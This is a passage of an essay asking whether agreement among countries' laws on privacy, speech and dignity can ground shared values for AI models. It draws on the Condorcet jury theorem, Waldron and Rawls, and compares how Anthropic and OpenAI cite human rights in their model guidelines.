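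**Independence.** Privacy laws are the least independent, because so many countries modelled theirs on Europe's. Some speech laws also share a source. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Myanmar all punish deliberate insults to religion under provisions that go back to a section British India added to its penal code in 1927, so their agreement reflects one drafting decision rather than four. India's parliament kept the offence when it replaced the code in 2023, which is some evidence of what its present lawmakers value, though weaker than if they had written the rule from scratch.

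The fake-image laws are better evidence about values than most of the other examples of agreement. Several governments faced the same new technology within a few years, and South Korea tightened its law in 2024 after a domestic scandal over fakes shared on Telegram. Old prohibitions are even better evidence. The Babylonian Code of Hammurabi and China's Tang code both punished forms of fraud, though they were written more than two thousand years apart in societies that had no common lawmaker to copy.

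### How many votes are 172 laws worth?

A pollster who interviews 172 strangers learns more than one who interviews 172 people from a few large families, because relatives tend to give similar answers. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent answers with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between any two answers. Nobody has measured *r* for privacy laws, so what follows is only an illustration. If it were 0.1, Greenleaf's 172 laws would count as about 9.5 independent ones. If it were 0.5, they would count as about two.

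The formula's total also cannot exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, it stays below ten, and another 20 countries with privacy laws would add less than a tenth of a vote. If each country is right 60% of the time, a majority of 172 independent countries is right more than 99% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only about 73% of the time.

Even these figures are rough, because the formula was made for survey averages, and the reliability of a majority depends on who copies whom. In *Courts of Many Minds*, the political theorists Spiekermann and Goodin (2012) cite a proof that majorities in two groups can differ in reliability even when the correlation between each pair of voters is the same. Suppose again that each country is right 60% of the time, and that the correlation is 0.5. If all countries copy one leader on the same half of the questions and decide separately on the rest,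 the majority is right about 80% of the time. If each country instead copies the leader on its own random 71% of questions, the correlation is the same, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, like the leader, because the countries copying the leader on any given question are nearly always a majority.

Spiekermann and Goodin study what happens when courts decide one after another and can see earlier rulings. They build on a standard economic model of *information cascades*, in which people sensibly follow earlier decisions instead of their own evidence. Suppose two courts have recognised a right to have old convictions removed from search results. A third court has evidence against such a right, but it assumes that each earlier court had evidence as good as its own. Two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so it follows the earlier courts. Every later court is in the same position, so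 the rulings from the third onward add no information.

If each court's own evidence is right 60% of the time, and a court follows its own evidence in a tie, the cascade settles on the correct answer about 69% of the time, no matter how many more courts join.

The paper also covers courts that give their own evidence extra weight, as psychological experiments suggest people do, or that look back at only some earlier rulings. A little extra weight can help the group. If every court counts its own evidence double, a cascade starts only when one side is three rulings ahead, and it is then right about 77% of the time. Each court is slightly less accurate because it discounts the others, but its ruling gives later courts more information. For the same reason, Peru's decision to set a stricter deadline than the GDPR for reporting data breaches is more informative than another exact copy would be.

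Spiekermann and Goodin conclude that we learn little from the size of a majority unless we know the votes were independent. A vast electorate of independent voters who are each right 51% of the time will probably split about 51 to 49, and its majority will very likely be right. But voters who follow one mistaken leader can produce a landslide for the wrong answer. In privacy law, the EU is the obvious leader. It may well have been right to limit what companies can do with personal data, but the best evidence for that is its reasoning and how the rules have worked. The number of countries that followed it adds much less evidence than it seems to.

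One way to find more independent votes is to look at lower courts. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking* argues that the theorem applies little, if at all, where judges deliberate together and expect to set precedents, and that it fits routine trial-court decisions better. On this view, a few hundred ordinary rulings on whether to remove links to old convictions could be more informative than the landmark judgments, as long as the trial judges weren't all applying the same binding precedent.

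### Shared law as settled science

Waldron's defense of using foreign law makes copying much less of a problem. He was responding to *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. The majority cited foreign law to support its decision but never explained why an American court should care about it.

Waldron's explanation starts from the Roman idea of *ius gentium*, the law of nations. Roman law proper was for citizens, so the Romans handled disputes involving foreigners with rules they believed were common to Rome and its neighbours. At first they saw these rules as a mere convenience, but later, influenced by Greek ideas about natural law, they came to treat them as a model for other law. Waldron uses the term for the shared answers that different legal systems give to common problems.

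His example from ordinary domestic law is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). A man murdered his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under a valid will. The New York court refused the claim on the ground that nobody may profit from his own crime, a principle it traced to "universal law administered in all civilized countries".

Waldron compares this shared law to established science. If a new disease appeared in the United States, health officials would be foolish to consult only American research and ignore what doctors elsewhere had tried and which results others had confirmed. Judges and lawmakers in many countries have spent centuries on questions of guilt, punishment and rights. A scientific consensus is valuable partly because researchers check and build on each other's work, so on this account influence between countries can strengthen their agreement. Waldron accepts that a consensus can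 be wrong in either field. He also rejects borrowing a little from Britain and a little from France, because what matters is the whole body of mutually tested results. In *Partly Laws Common to All Mankind* (2012), he develops this into a theory of law based on consensus among nations rather than on natural law.

Waldron's view and the jury theorem conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory that repeats another's experiment adds evidence even though it borrowed the idea, because the experiment could have failed, whereas reprinting the result adds none. Similarly, a borrowed law adds evidence only if someone in the borrowing country tested it and could have rejected it.

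Some courts examine the reasoning behind a foreign rule before deciding whether to adopt it. Brazil's Supreme Court did this before it rejected a general right to be forgotten, and South Africa's Constitutional Court examined American reasoning on racial discrimination in detail before rejecting it. If courts like these had accepted the foreign rule, their agreement would have been some evidence for it. A government's agreement is much weaker evidence when it copies the GDPR mainly to keep data flowing from Europe, because it can do that without judging whether the law's values are right.

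Law also gets less clear feedback than science. A vaccine trial can be judged by how many people fall ill, but no comparable measurement shows whether Germany or the United States better balances privacy and a free press. Much legislation is also a bargain between interest groups. Waldron admits that he won't persuade people who see law as a matter of will, in which the only question is whose will should prevail. He is probably right that some law is closer to problem-solving, but his comparison fits *Riggs* much better than a statute written to satisfy a trading partner.

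Waldron also gives shared law a smaller role than a developer would. Where a country already has its own rule, he wants the law of nations to guide how that rule develops, not replace it. He adds that other countries' experience can help us decide which norms should vary with local circumstances. So even if he is right about how we should learn from foreign law, it doesn't follow that a model should apply the shared rule everywhere.

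### Are the jurors answering the same question?

Rosenkranz, in *Condorcet and the Constitution* (2007), argued that the jury theorem is a poor guide to interpreting the US Constitution. Condorcet imagined people everywhere looking for the correct answers to the same questions, but the framers had a more local vision. They divided decisions among two chambers of Congress, the states and juries, so that people with different perspectives would answer slightly different questions. Rosenkranz argued that this design excludes foreign governments from the group whose votes the theorem would count.

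In *On Learning from Others*, Posner and Sunstein (2007) replied that whether Condorcet influenced the founders has no bearing on whether his theorem gives courts a reason to consult foreign law. They said they had meant to identify when any court, or any other institution, should pay attention to what others have decided, not to defend the Supreme Court's practice. They repeated that foreign rulings deserve little attention if the courts share a systematic bias, are in a cascade, or are deciding something irrelevant to the issue at hand.

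That is a good answer to the historical argument, and a developer isn't interpreting the US Constitution anyway. But Rosenkranz's point about the question each juror answers is a serious problem for AI. Legislatures and courts have decided whether the state should punish Holocaust deniers, but not whether a chatbot should help them. Even if a hundred legislatures were right about punishment, a developer would need another argument to decide whether the chatbot should help.

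### Which countries get a vote?

*Roper* also shows how much depends on whom we count. According to Young, in *Foreign Law and the Denominator Problem* (2005), 20 of the 50 American states still allowed the death penalty for crimes committed by juveniles, and they contained about 42% of the population. Of the 30 that didn't, 12 had no death penalty at all. The same 20 states therefore look very different depending on the comparison:

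| Who is counted | Share that allowed the juvenile death penalty |
|---|---|
| American states with a death penalty | 20 of 38, a majority |
| All American states | 20 of 50, a large minority |
| Countries of the world | The United States alone |

Justice Antonin Scalia compared counting the states without a death penalty to polling the Amish about electric cars. Young criticized the move from counting American states to counting the world's countries, which turned a divided United States into an outlier. He also complained that the Court counted countries without examining their reasons. He argued that a well-reasoned minority view could persuade a court that looks abroad to learn something, but a court that only counts countries gives their choices authority regardless of the reasons behind them.

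Young compares citing foreign law to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends", borrowing an old joke about lawyers who search the records of legislative debates. A developer would also have to choose which legal systems to count. Bans on Holocaust denial are common in Europe and rare elsewhere, so they look like a consensus or an exception depending on which countries are included. No way of weighting the countries is neutral either. Counting each country equally ignores population, but weighting by population gives India and China together more than a third of the total.

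Waldron would let courts leave out legal systems they have reason to distrust, just as health officials would ignore a disreputable laboratory. That is reasonable, but the choice of which systems to leave out can decide the result. When the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygamy in 1879, it appealed to a real consensus, but only among the countries it had chosen, "the northern and western nations of Europe". It noted that polygamy was mostly found in Asia and Africa.

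There are two partial remedies. A developer can set the criteria for including legal systems before looking at the result, using something other than the norm in dispute, such as whether judges can rule against the government. It can also count the systems in several ways and rely most on norms that hold up under every count. A ban on death threats would hold up under almost any choice of countries, but support for a ban on blasphemy would depend on which countries were included.

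### Is there a right answer to find?

The jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer. If moral views are more like tastes, a majority of countries can't be right about free speech, just as a majority of diners can't be right that coffee is better than tea.

Part of the reply is that disputes about values often include factual questions. Whether hate-speech laws reduce violence has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. In 1997 the US Supreme Court looked at Dutch experience with assisted suicide to judge whether allowing it might encourage other forms of euthanasia. Young considers this sort of use of foreign experience relatively uncontroversial. For the moral questions, the theorem needs only a standard that is separate from the votes, such as what people would accept if they were well informed and impartial, so it doesn't require mysterious moral facts.

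Competence is harder to establish. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no similar way to check whether a country's law on religious satire is right. Spiekermann and Goodin cite the philosopher Franz Dietrich's argument that the theorem's two main assumptions can't be justified at the same time. On a single question, we may be able to treat the judges as independent, but we can't be sure they are better than chance, because the available evidence might mislead everyone. Across many questions, we may have good reason to trust the judges on average, but their errors will tend to coincide on the questions where the evidence is misleading.

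Spiekermann and Goodin think that most worries about competence are really worries about independence. Judges are unlikely to do worse than a coin toss unless something misleads many of them at once. This happened with slavery. In one society after another, slave owners and people who depended on them made the law, and the enslaved had no say. Many legislatures can therefore make the same mistake without copying each other if the people who run them share an interest.

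Agreement among legal systems is weaker evidence about values when the governments that agree benefit from it. For example, many governments exempt their police and intelligence services from data privacy rules. All of these governments benefit from the exemptions, so the popularity of the exemptions is weak evidence that they are right. A government's agreement to limit its own power is stronger evidence, provided it respects the limit.

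### What is an autocrat's law worth?

The same reasoning applies to autocracies. China's ban on AI output that harms the country's image protects the people who wrote it, so it is evidence of their interests but very little evidence about whether the ban is good. But autocracies also have judges and officials who deal with ordinary wrongs. Chinese regulators have seen what companies can do with customers' data, so their rules against misuse may be real evidence about values, although the drafters also borrowed from Europe. Leaving out every autocratic law would exclude that evidence.

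It would also make the remaining jury less varied. Young describes how judges from different countries increasingly meet and see themselves as part of a common enterprise. He suspects this contact shapes their moral views, partly because people tend to adopt their peers' opinions. A jury of only established democracies might have better motives than one that included every state, but its members would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

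Whether a law contains information about right and wrong is a separate question from whether it reflects what the country's people think. An autocracy's laws are much weaker evidence of public opinion than a democracy's, because nobody could vote against them and objecting may be dangerous. Democratic laws don't always match public opinion either. Young cites polls suggesting that European countries abolished the death penalty despite broad public support for it. A developer who wants to know what Saudis think about privacy will learn more by asking them than by reading the kingdom's data protection law, though people who fear the police may not answer frankly.

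## Is legal agreement an overlapping consensus?

Even if a norm is right, an AI company needs a further reason to apply it to people who never chose it. That reason could come from what the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different worldviews accept the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. If legal systems agreed in this way, a developer could tell a user in Jakarta that a privacy rule wasn't an American import, because people around her already accepted it for their own reasons.

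### What Rawls required

Rawls asked how citizens who disagree about God and the good life can live under one set of laws without some of them imposing their beliefs on the rest. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he answered that citizens need to agree only on principles of justice for their main political, social and economic institutions. He developed this answer further in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

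In Rawls's example, three groups support the basic liberties of a democracy for different reasons. One group's faith leads it to toleration. Another holds a liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider theory but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the real case of the Second Vatican Council, where in 1965 the Catholic bishops based religious freedom on human dignity, which they said people know through both revelation and reason. An atheist can support the same freedom without accepting the revelation.

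In an overlapping consensus, a group that gains power goes on supporting the agreed principle. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an agreement that the parties keep only because it suits the present balance of interests or power. His typical example is a treaty between rival states, each of which would pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions changed. Similarly, Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought rulers should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side became dominant.

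Legal agreement falls short of an overlapping consensus in two ways. Rawls was describing citizens with moral views, while a statute shows only that a government adopted a rule, not why it did so or whether the people who live under the rule accept it. Rawls also called agreement on principles "worthless" unless people agree on how to reason about applying them. Countries that protect "privacy" but can't agree on what counts as a violation don't meet that condition.

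Rawls looked for shared ideas in a democracy's public political culture, which includes its constitution and its courts' interpretations of it. Someone could treat the world's bills of rights as a similar source of shared ideas. But Rawls then developed these ideas into a conception of justice and asked whether citizens could support it from within their own worldviews. He was also writing about a single democratic society, where citizens can argue over its legal texts and change them.

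### Washington and Beijing on human control

A recent agreement between rival states shows how hard it is to tell a consensus from a modus vivendi. On 19 November 2026 President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen and said their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

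Xi's statement covers all AI, while Bessent's covers only military decisions. A human can also be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving a list of targets too quickly to check it. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

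There is some evidence of stability. Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024)), so the general idea has survived a change of American president. But Rawls's test concerns a change in relative power. If one country built a military AI that would win a war if nobody slowed it down, and then removed humans from the decision, that would show the agreement had been a modus vivendi from the start.

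Nobody can run that test in advance, but a modus vivendi seems the better description for now. Both countries have an obvious interest in avoiding an accidental war, and they are still in dispute over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Such an agreement can still save lives, but it gives a developer little reason to think that Americans and Chinese people share a value, and it doesn't settle which humans should be in control.

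### A shorter list for the whole world

Rawls extended his theory to relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He considered some non-liberal societies acceptable. These "decent" peoples don't attack their neighbours, they respect basic human rights, and their governments consult every group. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people can practise other religions without fear. Its citizens can protest, and officials must give them a serious reply.

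Rawls argued that liberal and decent peoples would both accept a short list of human rights:

- life, including subsistence and security
- freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation
- some liberty of conscience, though not necessarily equal liberty
- personal property
- similar treatment of similar cases

A liberal constitution would add equal political rights and much broader freedom of speech.

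In a footnote, Rawls classed Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as "human rights proper", subject to some questions of interpretation, but thought Article 1, on equal dignity, was better described as a liberal aspiration. Articles 3 to 18 include privacy (Article 12) but not freedom of expression (Article 19). Rawls didn't discuss the privacy or expression articles there, so the footnote is weak evidence of his views on them. Still, it is a difficulty for anyone who cites him in support of a global rule on speech or dignity.

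Rawls produced his list of human rights by asking what a society needs in order to be a system of cooperation instead of rule by force, not by checking what governments accept. He held that these rights bind even "outlaw states" that reject them. In *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, Herr (2022) argues that an overlapping consensus is the account of human rights most consistent with Rawls's theory, but she has to reconstruct that view from clues in his book.

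Rawls also warned liberal peoples against pressing decent ones to become liberal, since disrespect can cause lasting resentment. He meant governments, and an AI company imposes no sanctions, but a country whose schools and offices depend on a foreign model could have a similar complaint. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) make this complaint on behalf of Africa, Latin America and other regions that mostly buy AI from abroad. They object that people who can't afford to build their own models have to accept the assumptions of those who can. They don't think Western values are wrong, but they want these regions to help decide what counts as a harm or a benefit.

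### Agreement without shared reasons

Jacques Maritain, who had advised the Declaration's negotiators to set aside their theories, told of someone who was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain expected the dispute to return when people had to rank the rights and limit one for the sake of another, as courts and chatbots have to do.

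Even the agreement on the list was incomplete. Forty-eight countries voted for the Declaration in 1948 and none voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor started from Maritain's story. In an unforced consensus, people accept the same norms of conduct without pressure, while keeping incompatible beliefs about why the norms are right. Taylor separated a norm from its justification and its legal form. A society can condemn torture without adopting the Western idea of a right that each person owns and can claim in court. His main example was a group of Thai Buddhist reformers who came to support democracy and human rights through the principle of nonviolence. Taylor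 thought such agreements would be fragile unless people later learned to understand each other's reasons.

"Unforced" is a demanding word for much of the world's privacy law, since countries such as Kenya also wanted access to the EU market.

Rawls looked for agreement on more abstract principles, but Cass Sunstein noticed that people often agree more easily on specific questions. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it and another because it might yield a medicine, yet both can support the same law. This is an incompletely theorised agreement, like the one behind the laws on fake sexual images. Sunstein also described cases where people share an abstract principle but disagree about how it applies, which he thought was common when countries write constitutions.

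The word "dignity" in 160 constitutions mostly fits that last description. Agreement on cases is more useful to a developer, because a model has to answer particular requests. But people who agree on cases for different reasons may disagree when a new one comes up. General principles don't solve this either. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of the human judgments used to train models, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer.

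The American philosopher Joshua Cohen agreed that a statement of human rights shouldn't rest on one philosophy. But in *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004) he denied that the list of rights must therefore be very short. In his view, people who limit it to, say, protection from violence are treating the world's moral traditions as fixed. Confucians and Muslims argue among themselves about what their traditions require, and they may find good reasons in those traditions to support more rights than their governments now accept.

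Deriving values from the overlap of existing laws gives the most repressive government a veto over the list, which is a strong objection to that method. Cohen's alternative is also risky, because a company in San Francisco could decide that Islam "really" supports whatever the company already believed. Such an interpretation is much more credible when it comes from people inside the tradition.

### The Bangkok Declaration and a reply from Islam

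In 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights. Their declaration accepted that human rights are universal, but added that people must bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. It also opposed making development aid conditional on human rights.

Many of these countries weren't yet independent when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration, so they had a fair complaint about who wrote it. But the governments also stood to gain from weaker scrutiny. More than a hundred Asian campaign groups met in Bangkok around the same time and issued their own declaration, which rejected cultural practices that violate universal rights. A developer who took the governments' text as the view of Asia would have ignored the Asians who disagreed.

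Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar, took the charge of parochialism seriously. He thought people would not follow human-rights standards for long if they saw them as foreign, so each culture had to find support for them through its own internal debate. In *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), he built on the work of his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha. Taha read the Quran's earlier verses, revealed in Mecca, as a universal message of equality and religious freedom, and many of the later ones, revealed in Medina, as rules for a seventh-century community. Classical jurists had let the Medinan verses override the Meccan ones where they conflicted. Taha and An-Na'im argued that Muslims today could reverse this choice.

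An-Na'im acknowledged that his argument had limits. The Quran prescribes amputation for theft, and he doubted that believers could declare a punishment set by God to be cruel. He thought they could limit its use by attaching strict conditions. Sudan's government executed Taha in 1985, so starting the debate An-Na'im wanted can be deadly. His work shows that there is an Islamic argument for human rights, but not how many Muslims accept it.

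### Overlapping consensus reaches AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, brought Rawls's idea into AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argued that even someone who had found the true morality couldn't persuade everybody else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He first considered aligning AI with the principles of justice that each society endorses, but thought this would work only up to a point, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent groups with different moralities still come into conflict, and AI, like the internet, might be hard to divide by country.

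Human rights were Gabriel's leading candidate for global principles. People defend them on religious, contractual and practical grounds, and scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But Gabriel thought that rights not to be harmed, which have wide support, often give an AI little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Another limitation is that human rights mainly concern how states treat people.

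Gabriel then looked at agreement among ethics codes for AI. A review of 84 codes had found that they converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but disagreed substantially about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America were underrepresented. Gabriel asked whether the shared terms were "placeholders" that hid disagreement, and concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus "may be premature". The shared terms in constitutions can hide disagreement too, although courts have at least had to say what those terms mean in real disputes.

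Gabriel has since put more weight on procedure. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes, because developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence* (Gabriel and Franklin) similarly proposes impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles. On this approach, agreement among many statutes would matter less than whether the people affected had a fair hearing. A democratic parliament may have given its own citizens a fair hearing, but it didn't hear from users abroad.

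Other critics doubt that current methods can make a model's controversial answers legitimate. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov found crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and written constitutions all inadequate where reasonable people disagree. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns that a model's calm, moderate answer can hide that people hold incompatible views. Users may then mistake one morality, such as the liberalism common in universities and technology companies, for a neutral standpoint.

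*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) recommends keeping such conflicts visible, so that a model neither echoes the user's opinion nor drops its own under pressure. This is good advice for a question about abortion, where the model can explain who disagrees and why. It helps less when a user asks for a cartoon of Muhammad, because the model must either draw it or decline.

### Do people share the values in their laws?

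Opinion surveys can partly answer this. In 2015 the Pew Research Center asked 40,786 people in 38 countries what others should be free to say in public. In the median country, 80% would allow criticism of the government's policies, but only 35% would allow statements offensive to their religion, and 35% statements offensive to minorities. Opinion on statements offensive to minorities resembled national law in at least two countries. In Germany, 70% thought the government should be able to prevent them, compared with 28% in the United States.

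The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found similar variation in a newer survey of adults in 33 countries, conducted in late 2024 and published in 2025. On its 100-point index of support for free speech, Norway and Denmark scored about 87, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan scored in the mid-50s. Hungary and Venezuela were also near the top, even though their governments had put heavy pressure on the press. Support had fallen since 2021 in more than half of the countries, including the United States.

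The polling firm Ipsos and the Canadian think tank CIGI surveyed 25,229 internet users in 25 economies in 2018 and 2019, and 78% said they were concerned about their privacy online. Few surveys ask about dignity directly, but Amnesty International commissioned one on torture in 2014, with more than 21,000 respondents in 21 countries. Of the respondents, 82% wanted clear rules against torture, yet 36% thought torture was sometimes justified to protect the public. That second share was 74% in both China and India and 12% in Greece.

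These surveys measure whether people support a norm, but Rawls's overlapping consensus also depends on why they support it. Someone may favour free speech because her party is out of power and change her mind after it wins. Even so, the results suggest that the law can understate or overstate what people agree on. Public support for the right to criticise the government is broader than the legal protection for it, while support for the ban on torture is weaker than the treaties imply.

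### Privacy, speech and dignity

Rawls set his standard for laws that the state enforces. A chatbot's refusal is much milder than state coercion, especially if the user can switch to another model, so a developer may sometimes need less than a full overlapping consensus. This argument is weaker if all the leading models have the same rule.

**Privacy.** Many countries limit what companies can do with personal data, but for different reasons, so this is an incompletely theorised agreement. Europeans tend to defend the limits on grounds of dignity, while some governments adopted them partly for trade. For a government that cared only about trade, the law is a modus vivendi that might not outlast the EU's market power. But dozens of countries passed such laws before the GDPR, and people in many places worry about their data, so an overlapping consensus could develop. There is no overlapping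 consensus on privacy from the state, since many governments exempt their police and intelligence services.

The answer is more mixed for speech. Bans on fraud and death threats probably come closest to an overlapping consensus, because religious and secular moralities condemn both for their own reasons, and countries have kept these bans through revolutions and changes in the balance of power. There is no consensus of any kind on blasphemy, insults to rulers or the discussion of homosexuality. Large majorities in most countries Pew surveyed support the freedom to criticise the government, but many of the world's legal systems punish such criticism. A developer who protects it everywhere can therefore appeal to what people say they want, but not to agreement among their laws.

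The core of dignity, including the bans on slavery and torture, is a good candidate for an overlapping consensus because many moral traditions support it, although the torture survey shows that many people would make exceptions. Beyond that core, people all use the word "dignity" but disagree about what it requires. The incompletely theorised agreement against posting fake sexual images is enough to justify refusing to make the picture of the colleague, because every reason behind those laws counts against making it. If the colleague asks for the picture herself, a law based on consent gives the model no reason to refuse, but one based on obscenity still might.

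## Has a shared standard drawn from law been tried?

To base an AI's values on constitutions and human-rights treaties, a developer has to turn rules for governments into rules for software that answers questions and carries out tasks for customers. Researchers and AI companies have tried several ways to do this. Before they did, Meta, which owns Facebook, had set up an outside board that judges users' posts partly by human-rights law.

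### Rights as limits on an AI's plans

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that every AI system should respect people's negative rights, which protect them from interference such as torture. The proposal leaves out positive rights, which entitle people to things like schooling or pensions, because the state is the natural provider of these and it would make little sense to require every AI system to supply them.

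Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to increase the income from a block of flats. One profitable plan is to cut off the heating until tenants on cheap leases move out. Under the proposal, the agent would recognise that this plan violates the tenants' rights and discard it before comparing the remaining plans for profit. The landlord still sets the goal, but the tenants' rights limit how the agent can pursue it.

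Bajgar and Horenovsky wanted principles general enough for unforeseen situations and accepted widely enough for countries to enforce them together. A long list of narrow rules isn't general enough, and "human values" as a whole aren't accepted widely enough. They think rights to life, property and physical security meet both requirements, because criminal law around the world protected these things long before anyone called them human rights. People would only have to agree on the results, even if their religious or political reasons differed.

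A word like "security" is still too vague for a machine to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define a behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular adjudication system would judge that it does. The AI would learn to predict those rulings from past cases and other sources, much as a lawyer does for a client. Courts eventually have to answer yes or no, so their answers could serve as training labels. A tribunal would hear only a small minority of cases directly.

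Predictions are uncertain, and almost every action carries some risk. A delivery robot that had to avoid any chance of injuring someone could never leave the warehouse. The proposal therefore attaches a very large but finite penalty to a violation. The robot can then operate despite a one-in-a-billion risk of injury, but the penalty strongly favors slowing down near a school.

Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that their constraints wouldn't give an AI good goals, that they offer no finished technical method, and that parts of their argument assume future systems much better at predicting the effects of their actions. They also set aside military and security uses, where governments are especially likely to want exceptions. They expect countries to agree more easily on rights against AI than on rights against the state, because even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous machines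 violating rights in their streets. That is plausible for a robot acting on its own, but much less so for an AI that the government directs, for example to find its critics.

The proposal also suits an agent that acts in the world better than it suits a chatbot that answers questions. If a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the king, writing it doesn't threaten anyone's life or property, and declining doesn't stop the user from writing one. Both responses respect the rights that Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with, so the developer needs another way to choose between them.

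They accept that nobody can rank conflicting rights in advance. A court weighs free speech against privacy on the facts of each case, and they suggest an AI could learn to imitate this balancing. But courts in Luxembourg and Washington would probably disagree about the woman with the old shoplifting conviction, so a model trained on both sets of rulings would get contradictory lessons. The proposal therefore needs one tribunal and one convention for it to interpret, and countries haven't created either.

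### What Anthropic kept from the Universal Declaration

Anthropic tried something simpler in its 2023 constitution, a list of short instructions for comparing possible answers. Several of the instructions came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One was to prefer the answer that most discouraged torture, slavery and cruelty. Others were to prefer answers that showed respect for privacy and reputation, or for freedom of thought, expression and religion.

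The company wrote in *Claude's Constitution* (2023) that it chose the Declaration because it seemed to be one of the most representative sources of human values available. People from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted it, and the company said all 193 UN member states had ratified it at least in part. States can't ratify the Declaration because it is not a treaty, but every UN member has ratified at least one of the human-rights treaties that followed.

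Anthropic didn't think the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was enough by itself. The Declaration dates from 1948 and doesn't cover impersonating people online, so the company also borrowed from Apple's terms of service. It took other principles from rules that the AI lab DeepMind had written for a chatbot, and added some about how a non-Western audience might receive an answer.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of training in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. A model drafts an answer, a copy criticises it using one randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises the draft. Later, a model compares two answers using another randomly chosen principle, and developers use its preferences for further training.

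Random selection matters when principles conflict. If the training process draws the privacy principle for a question about an old conviction, the answer that withholds the conviction will probably win, but if it draws the free expression principle, the answer that repeats the newspaper report might win. A judge would weigh both interests in the same case, but each comparison in training uses only one of them, and the finished model ends up with some mixture of the results.

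In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that mostly explains why the model should behave in certain ways. The company thought a model that understood the reasons would cope better with new situations. The 2026 text doesn't cite the Universal Declaration, but it keeps much of the content. It includes opposition to torture among the basic norms most people share, and it lists privacy, equality, and political and religious freedom among many considerations to weigh. It absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and producing child sexual abuse material.

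The new constitution also treats law as incomplete. Under it, the model should refuse to take part in something terrible even if the law permits it, as a person with a conscience would. The model should also act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different worldviews could reasonably accept. That is closer to Gabriel's search for principles that people can justify to each other than to a list of what governments have signed. Anthropic made the change for reasons to do with how models learn, so it isn't evidence that the Declaration contained the wrong values. But the company no longer relies on the Declaration's authority to justify the model's values.

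### OpenAI's red lines

OpenAI still appeals to human rights by name. Its Model Spec opens with "red-line principles", which OpenAI describes as public commitments about how it trains and deploys models and how they behave. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 rewrite left them unchanged. In the 2025 text, OpenAI calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission and says nobody should use its models to facilitate genocide, war crimes, torture, human trafficking or forced labour. International treaties ban all of these. In another red line, OpenAI commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

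The two companies' texts compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights source | Universal Declaration, among others | None cited | "Human rights", with no treaty named in the red lines |
| Torture | Prefer answers that discourage it | Contrary to norms most people share | Never facilitate it |
| Privacy | Prefer answers that respect it | One consideration among many | A red line for people's interactions with AI |
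| Freedom of expression | Prefer answers that respect it | One consideration among many | Not a red line |
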